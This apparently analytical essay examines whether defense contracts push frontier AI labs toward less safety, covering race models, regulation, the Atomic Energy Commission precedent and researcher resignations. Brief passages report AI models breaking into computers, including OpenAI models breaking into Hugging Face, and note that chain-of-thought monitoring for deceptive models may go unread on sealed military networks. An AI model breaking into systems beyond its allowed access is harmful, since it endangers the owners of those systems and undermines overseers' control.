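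None of these offices decides when a lab releases a commercial model. But as the military tests less, its safety depends more on the lab's testing, and a lab that wants to be faster than its competitors has a reason to test less too.

### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to skimp on safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

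The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams ("enmity" in the paper). A team doesn't care which team succeeds when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d, the leader would like to be very safe, but extra safety lowers its score and makes it easier for the other team to overtake it by taking more risk. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the other team has no reason to try, which is d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

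| Lead (d) | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, the trailing team has nothing to gain from racing. It can win only by cutting its safety level below 0.2, which gives it less than a 20% chance of success, so racing is worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2, because it gives a 40% chance of an outcome that the trailing team values at 0.5. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the trailing team would have raced, because it could have won with a safety level just under 0.3, while letting the leader win would have been worth only 0.25.

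The model contains no governments, customers or contracts, so applying it to defense ties is only an illustration. But it does show how those ties could make labs either more or less safe. If labs come to see themselves as serving rival militaries, hostility rises and the leading lab becomes less safe. If government help stops a foreign rival from stealing a lab's work, the lab keeps a bigger lead and can take more precautions. In the model, doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the hostility.

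Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger in their model was lowest when no team knew any team's ability, including its own. Telling a lab in a classified briefing that a foreign rival was catching up might therefore persuade it to cut corners on safety, though the warning might also help the lab defend itself.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that only the first powerful AI matters and that only the winner's precautions affect whether there is a disaster. The paper also assumes that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that each team makes the best choice it can given what the others do. In reality, labs release many models, can fix some faults after release, and may find that safety work improves a product. The paper doesn't estimate any real lab's lead or hostility.

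Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's position in a race affects its caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They tended to become more careful when they were ahead, but kept taking risks when they fell behind. Lab executives may behave differently when the risks are real.

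*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down or stop at any time, and finds that racing isn't inevitable. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high enough, going slowly becomes the stable outcome because each firm has enough to lose. At danger levels in between, either racing or going slowly can last.

### Commercial competition is the more obvious cause

In all of these models, labs race even without defense contracts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In its main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research.

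Gan estimates that the commercial contest accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing in a high-danger scenario and 44% in a lower-danger one. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the harm its speed might cause. To get these figures, Gan assumed how fast the labs would race and then calculated how strong the contest had to be to explain that speed. The model shows that a commercial prize could be enough to cause a dangerous race, but not that it is the cause.

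People at the labs also mostly blame competition. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company, and each country, was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their statement doesn't mention defense contracts. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

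A defense contract would add to this pressure if it made being first noticeably more valuable. For the largest labs, the contracts so far look too small to do that. The July 2025 awards are capped at $200 million per company. When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, its chief executive had just been promoting a $240 billion backlog, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. A full $200 million award would be less than 0.1% of that backlog. The comparison is rough because a backlog is orders Google has yet to deliver, not a year's revenue.

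Anthropic expected the full set of government measures against it to cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the ceiling on its award. This suggests that the contract was a small part of its business. It also shows that contract size can understate the government's influence, since officials threatened much more than the contract.

Labs may also care more about future contracts than present ones. The Next Web reports that Project Maven was worth only a few million dollars when Google left it in 2018, and that Palantir's Maven investment has since grown to $13 billion. The department has requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027. Most of that would presumably go to things other than language models, but a lab could reasonably accept a small contract now for a chance at a larger one.

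In the clearest 2026 cases of the government changing a release, it held the release back rather than speeding it up. The Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and Trump's voluntary testing program lets agencies see powerful models before other trusted partners do. Even if the government wants models quickly for its own soldiers, it may want them to reach everyone else more slowly.

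### Labs that held back

OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because it didn't feel that its "safeguards and systems were ready". If so, it gave up some defense business to allow more time for safety. But this is OpenAI's own explanation, published to defend a rushed deal while some technical safeguards were still under negotiation. OpenAI may have resisted the pressure for months and then given in over a few days.

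Google advanced in a $100 million contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. On February 11, 2026, it told the government that it was leaving the contest. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

This is good evidence that Google could turn down defense money, but it is little evidence about release speed. Google wasn't holding back a general-purpose model, and two months later it agreed to supply Gemini for classified work. In February 2025, it had also deleted a passage in its AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

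OpenAI also paused some training while it had a classified contract. Altman said the company was forced to do so after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a lab with a defense contract can still pause training, at least after a serious incident.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed training its next model even though no incident had forced it to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the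 company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

The delay shows that a leading lab can slow down voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about the effect of defense contracts, because the Department of Defense had already excluded Anthropic, so the company had no current business with the department to lose by falling behind. A similar delay at OpenAI or Google would be stronger evidence.

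*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was presenting a normal gap as a pause. Outsiders can't easily check this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, saying the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

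Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expect it to make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median effect of two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

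Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and six weeks could use up most of that lead. Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would appear, and Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is on hold. A delay can therefore set the lab back against its rivals while postponing dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

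Delaying the use of new models in AI development may achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continued it as AI took over more of the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay full automation by about two months.

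National security concerns still limit how far Amodei is willing to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he opposes stopping it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company was shut out of defense work when he wrote this, so rivalry between states can put pressure on a lab even without a defense contract.

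## Do governments regulate their AI suppliers less?

Amodei's proposed waiting period would need a law, and the government that would enforce it also buys AI from most leading American labs. Officials who depend on a lab's models may hesitate to restrict the lab. The Trump administration declined to impose binding safety rules on frontier AI in 2026, but the desire for economic growth, ideology and lobbying explain that decision at least as well as defense contracts do.

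### How buying could weaken regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, which economists call regulatory capture. A few companies stand to lose a lot from a new rule, while each member of the public gains only a little, so the companies work much harder to shape it. This can happen in any industry, but government purchases could make it worse.

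If the military relies on one lab's model to sort intelligence reports, military officials have a reason to oppose a regulator who wants to take that model off the market for two months of tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees it as an advantage that few companies can afford to train the largest models, since regulators can concentrate on five to ten of them. But a government with so few suppliers will also find it hard to replace one.

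Officials can have conflicting jobs, too. The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and controls their export, but its job is also to promote American business. People also move between the government and the labs. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, the Army made several technology executives, including one from OpenAI, officers in its reserve. Such people bring useful knowledge, but officials might go easy on companies they hope to work for later. The moves themselves aren't evidence of favors.

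Labs can also argue that any rule that slows them down helps China, and having military customers makes that argument more convincing. Lawmakers often exempt military work from safety laws, so a lab may face fewer rules for its defense products than for its commercial ones.

### How buying could strengthen it

Officials who use a model every day learn what it can do, so they rely less on what the company tells them. They also want the model to be reliable, and a large customer can demand safety features before the law requires them.

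Safety standards for government purchases can shape the regulation of a whole industry, as they did with American cars. In 1964, Congress ordered the General Services Administration, which buys the government's vehicles, to set safety standards for them. Two years later, Congress passed a law to regulate all new cars, and the first standards under that law drew heavily on the agency's.

But buyers mostly demand the kinds of safety they want for themselves. Government drivers needed the same protection in a crash as everyone else. The Department of Defense wants AI that works reliably and that spies can't steal, and Congress has used military purchasing to push for better security. The department has much less reason to ask for limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because those limits would apply to it. In 2026, it used its buying power to get such limits removed.

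### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known American case of one agency both promoting and regulating a technology. Congress created it in 1946 to control nuclear technology, including weapons, and in 1954 also told it to encourage private nuclear power and make sure the plants were safe. Some of the companies in the private nuclear power business were already AEC suppliers. General Electric, for example, made plutonium for the AEC at Hanford in Washington State and sold reactors to power companies.

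The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956, the AEC's expert committee on reactor safety advised that it didn't have enough information to be sure the planned Fermi reactor near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the report and approved construction anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but it didn't release a dangerous amount of radiation.

A larger dispute concerned emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the emergency water was expected to reach the simulated core but did not. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own researchers said they doubted that its cooling standards were adequate. In 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the AEC's other work, including weapons,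 to a separate agency.

The case shows that an agency may hide or discount safety warnings when it also wants the industry to succeed. It is weaker evidence about how buying from an industry affects regulation, because the AEC wanted nuclear power to grow for reasons that had little to do with its own purchases. The split did not fully solve the problem, since a presidential commission found after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator. The AEC had also begun tightening its requirements before 1974, under pressure from courts and critics, so simply comparing the years before and after the split would be misleading.

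The nuclear weapons plants are a closer parallel to military AI. Private contractors ran the plants for the government without the safety licenses that commercial reactors needed. The officials who needed the plutonium also oversaw the safety of making it. Hanford and several other sites became badly contaminated, and cleaning them up will take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Commercial reactors in the United States left no comparable contamination. The weapons plants were older, did dirtier work and operated in secret, so the exemption wasn't the only cause. Still, their record is good reason to worry about exempting military work from outside oversight.

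Trump's June order gives the NSA a conflict like the AEC's, because the agency uses AI and also has a role in regulating it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, decides which models the program covers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. CAISI is the obvious candidate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) points to the technical expertise concentrated there. But CAISI would have a conflict too, because its parent department promotes AI.

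Some people see advantages in combining the two jobs. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Sharing the benefits would give countries a reason to accept inspections. That argument applies less well to a national regulator, which can require companies to comply.

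### Who do the military exemptions protect?

The EU AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, even when a private company supplies them. If an army later lends such a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies. A lab that sells a model to both banks and armies must still follow the act's rules in its commercial business.

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which is a simple explanation for the exemption that doesn't involve suppliers. European governments have also protected AI companies for economic reasons. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the act for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and favored codes of conduct instead. They wanted Europe to have its own competitors to the American labs. France's leading contender, Mistral, was months old and not yet an important military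 supplier.

State laws in the United States have similar gaps. California's SB 53 doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, so a lab's duties to plan for such risks don't cover harm from lawful military use. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, came closer to rewarding suppliers by exempting work under contracts with the Department of Defense and some other federal bodies, unless the AI system helped make decisions about jobs or housing. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before its main requirements took effect, so the exemption was never tested.

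States have little constitutional power to regulate the federal government's own activities, which is a good reason for such exemptions. But the exemptions may still leave a serious gap if Congress doesn't fill it.

### Congress and military AI

Congress was making little progress on limits for military AI when Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Axios that congressional attention hadn't kept up with "the deepening linkage" between private AI and the military.

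The outlook improved in June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for military AI into its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them, intervene, and shut them down, and to keep records of how they select targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

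The committee's Republican majority accepted much of this text from a bill by two senior Democrats. It also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, and it omits a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It also gives testing duties to the department's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

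*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had reached only the committee stage. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final law.

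The slow progress is weak evidence that Congress protects AI suppliers. Most of the Senate's rules would bind the Department of Defense, so the department has its own reasons to resist them, whoever makes the models. If it succeeded, a lab's contract would be the main limit on uses that the law doesn't prohibit.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried harder to remove state AI rules than to write federal ones. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides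 laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

These efforts have had some effect without any new statute. A Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI died in Utah's Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

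A general dislike of state regulation explains the government's involvement in the Colorado case better than a wish to reward a military supplier by helping it fight a regulator. The task force's job is to challenge state AI laws regardless of who benefits. Success would also help developers that do no defense work, as well as Anthropic, which the Department of Defense had excluded.

A draft bill that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released in Congress in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those are the four labs that won defense awards in 2025,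 so being suppliers wouldn't have exempted them from the audits.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for changing the bill so that federal law would replace only weaker state rules. Democrats take over the House in January, which improves the chances of that change, but the Senate and Trump would also have to agree.

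### What changed after Mythos?

The strongest evidence that working with AI can make officials more cautious comes from Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the two models reshaped the administration's approach to AI policy because their hacking abilities revealed a risk to critical infrastructure. The administration had opposed "overly burdensome regulation" but now wanted to examine some models before release.

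It still did not impose binding rules. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), officials reportedly considered mandatory reviews, then dropped the idea. On May 21, Trump postponed signing even a voluntary version, saying it could "get in the way of that lead" over China and mentioning the jobs AI was creating. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also attributes the delay to industry complaints about overregulation.

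The draft order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30. This is good evidence that lobbying worked, but the companies had a commercial reason to avoid delay whether or not they sold anything to the government.

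People who follow AI policy disagreed about how much the order changed. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI and national security, welcomed it, saying it builds the government's ability to detect and respond to AI crises. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's approach. Republican Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted Congress to make reviews mandatory through a bill he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

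The government's toughest action was the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic ten days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

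When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would end up in the wrong hands), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So the government could restrict a powerful model even while the NSA was using a version of it. But it did so through an unpublished letter to one company, which gave other labs no rule to follow.

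### What reasons did officials give?

| Decision | Stated reason | Labs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the order in May | The lead over China, and jobs | All that might join the program |
| Ruling out mandatory licenses | Avoiding "overly burdensome regulation" | All |
| Opposing state AI laws | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | All |
| Export controls on two models | National security | Anthropic only |

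None of these reasons concerns the government's purchases, but officials would be unlikely to admit that they had regulated a supplier less strictly. Tucker reported that contracts and safety rules came up around the same time in August, but there is no public evidence that a company got a weaker rule in exchange for its services.

The order of events also makes supplier status a doubtful explanation, because the government bought AI under both Biden and Trump, but regulation changed when Trump took office. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. In 2024, Belfield attributed the new rules in several countries mainly to national security concerns. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude while Biden's requirements were in force. Trump revoked the order on his first day back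 in office in January 2025, six months before the Department of Defense announced its large awards.

The government's dependence on Anthropic did not protect the company either. The Department of Defense excluded Anthropic while relying on Claude for its classified work, and the NSA kept using the company's technology. If this is typical, an agency that needs a model will look for a way to keep using it but may do little to protect the lab from the rest of the government.

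### A better test

A good test would compare labs that sell to a government with similar labs under the same government that don't, and track how strictly officials treated both groups before and after the suppliers' first large contracts. It could measure how long officials take to act after learning of similar faults. The study would also have to account for governments choosing suppliers they already trust, since officials might treat those labs more gently even without a contract. Studying rules that apply to every lab would require comparing countries that buy a lot of AI from their own labs with countries that buy little.

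The United States offers few good comparisons because almost all its leading labs have sold AI to the government. Anthropic received an export order, while OpenAI, a supplier in good standing with its own model for cybersecurity, apparently did not. OpenAI's standing as a supplier may not be the reason, because the two companies' models and safeguards differed and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

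The break-ins by AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer are another possible test. The June order, as published by the White House, directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. There appears to be no public record of federal charges against any of the three companies. The lack of charges is consistent with equal treatment. But hacking laws generally require intent, and the companies apparently didn't intend the break-ins, so prosecutors may have had no case to drop as a favor.

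California may provide a better test in the next few years. Its attorney general enforces SB 53, and the state is also a customer, since the governor's office has promoted a partnership that gives state and local agencies a 50% discount on Claude. Researchers could compare how the state handles violations at Anthropic with similar violations at labs it doesn't buy from. California isn't responsible for national defense, so the results would show the effect of being a customer without the added pressure of national security.

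## Do safety researchers leave or stay away because of defense work?

Where the law sets few limits on military AI, a lab's caution depends heavily on its own staff. Few people have the skills for AI safety research, and those who object to military use may also be the most willing to tell managers that a model isn't ready. Suppose eight people on a safety team of 40 would fight a risky release, and four of them quit over a defense contract. The team would lose a tenth of its staff but half of the people who would argue for delay.

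At least five people who left OpenAI or Google in 2026 publicly linked their departures to military work. Only one of them, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, was clearly a safety researcher.

### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google worked on Project Maven, the military's drone-footage program, under an 18-month contract. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The protest ended Google's role in Maven, but the military still got the technology because Palantir took over the work.

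Google's retreat was unusual even then. As Aiken, Kagan and Page recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), some Microsoft employees asked the company in 2018 to drop its bid for a large military cloud contract. Microsoft kept bidding and won the contract the next year.

In February 2026, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. On April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on a network cut off from the internet. Google signed its classified agreement the same day. Managers didn't announce it to staff, who learned of it from news stories shared in group chats,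 according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

Employees had less leverage than in 2018. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven attributes this to layoffs across the industry and changes inside Google, which shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Refusing military work had also become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google gave up one small contract, but by April 2026 the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business.

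The drop from 4,000 signatures to 600 doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people objected. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of it. A third of the early signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

### How Alex Turner tried to stop the deal

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of the Google dispute. It gives only Turner's side, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. The New York Times did report on two of the episodes he describes.

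Turner didn't think Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought it might listen to a few people it couldn't easily replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February, Turner organized a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to oppose any deal that crossed "red lines".

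In March, Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it, eight of them through Turner. The Times reported that the brief added to officials' fears that Google might abandon military work, as it had with Maven.

Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner). It would have set two limits on government use:

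- Google's AI could not select and attack targets unless an identifiable person made an independent judgment about each attack. A system that suggested targets too quickly for anyone to review them properly would break this rule even if a person nominally approved each one.
- Google's AI could not turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who weren't already specific subjects of investigation. This covered data that an agency had bought as well as data it had collected.

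Any use related to either limit would have to run on a cloud service that Google could monitor and suspend. Google would remove general targeting and profiling abilities from any model it supplied for sealed networks.

A review body of seven senior staff would have checked contracts against the limits: four from AI research, two from the unit that sells to governments, and one from outside both. It could not have blocked a contract, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have included the number of times the chief executive overrode its findings. Google's leaders would have kept full control, but they could no longer have ignored the limits without employees finding out.

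At lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On April 1, Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him an assessment. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed the Pentagon deal, and he left the company on June 9, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner).

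Turner acknowledges that Google might have had a good reason for not responding, and that the Department of Defense would have rejected his terms. He hoped that Google would then turn down the contract, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. His story is therefore weak evidence that a better proposal could have changed the contract, but stronger evidence that a safety researcher couldn't get a decision before the company signed, even with a detailed plan and an instruction from the head of the lab to have it evaluated.

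Turner's objections were mostly about weapons and surveillance, but he also saw a danger from misalignment. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to have trained staff read its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Turner expects that, by default, no trained staff will do this on a sealed military network.

Dean left Google in August to start a company with three colleagues. He said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Turner knows of no public information linking Dean's departure to the military deal.

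### The union vote

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff at the company's London office sought union recognition in May, with 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the company backing the bid. The union would represent about 1,000 people if Google recognized it. The 98% covers only people who had already joined the union, and Google pointed out that employees in general hadn't voted.

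The workers asked Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance and to create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The wider campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

A right to refuse would help an engineer assigned to a military project but would do less for someone who improves a general-purpose model. That person's work could end up on a classified network even if they declined every defense assignment. One DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

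### Who left, and why?

| Person | Work | Departure in 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division | March | Surveillance and lethal autonomy needed "more deliberation" |
| Alex Turner | Alignment research at Google DeepMind | June | A classified deal without binding limits |
| René Mayrhofer | Security of Google's Android system | Announced in June | Google's military AI contracts |
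| Andreas Kirsch | AI research at Google DeepMind | October | Weak oversight of military AI and of future superintelligence |
| Sofia Liguori | AI for electricity grids at Google DeepMind | October | Military work for the United States and Israel |

Kalinowski, the only confirmed case at OpenAI in the table, wasn't opposed to all defense work. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). OpenAI stressed that she was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). OpenAI lost a senior employee over the deal, but her departure doesn't show that the deal weakened the safety team.

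Mayrhofer was also a security specialist rather than an AI safety researcher. Collins (2026) reported in *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* that a director was leaving over the contracts, and Turner identified the director as Mayrhofer. When Turner published his essay that summer, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

Kirsch's case is more directly about safety. He had criticized the contract publicly in April but stayed for almost six more months. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on BBC interviews with tech workers, Kirsch thought Google's governance was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings or to develop superintelligence safely later. He seems to have taken Google's handling of the military deal as evidence of how it would handle larger dangers.

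Liguori, however, left Google DeepMind because she didn't want to help a company whose technology might kill people or make war more brutal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with a wave of AI researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

Some safety researchers leave because they think their lab is moving too fast, regardless of who its customers are. So if a safety team shrank after a defense deal, the deal might not be the reason.

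Public resignations may undercount the people who leave over military work if contracts restrict what former staff can say. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several workers who had resigned from Google DeepMind or were leaving. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

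### What do AI workers think of defense work?

The best historical baseline is the 2020 survey by Aiken and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Only 7%, or at most 11 people, were extremely negative.

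The response rate was 4%, so the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't. The researchers removed references to defense and national security from some invitations, and the response rate stayed about the same. This suggests that the topic didn't put people off, though it doesn't show that respondents and non-respondents held the same views.

Respondents' most common reasons for avoiding defense work were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects or basic research than on battlefield uses. Those whose employers had held defense contracts were more positive about defense work than others. Experience may have eased their doubts, but people with strong objections may also have avoided those employers.

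Other research from before the 2026 disputes found considerable willingness to do defense work. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares two surveys and concludes that most tech professionals were comfortable working on defense projects. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) found that business leaders at AI companies considered the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. That finding covers the people who decide whether to bid, not the researchers who build the models.

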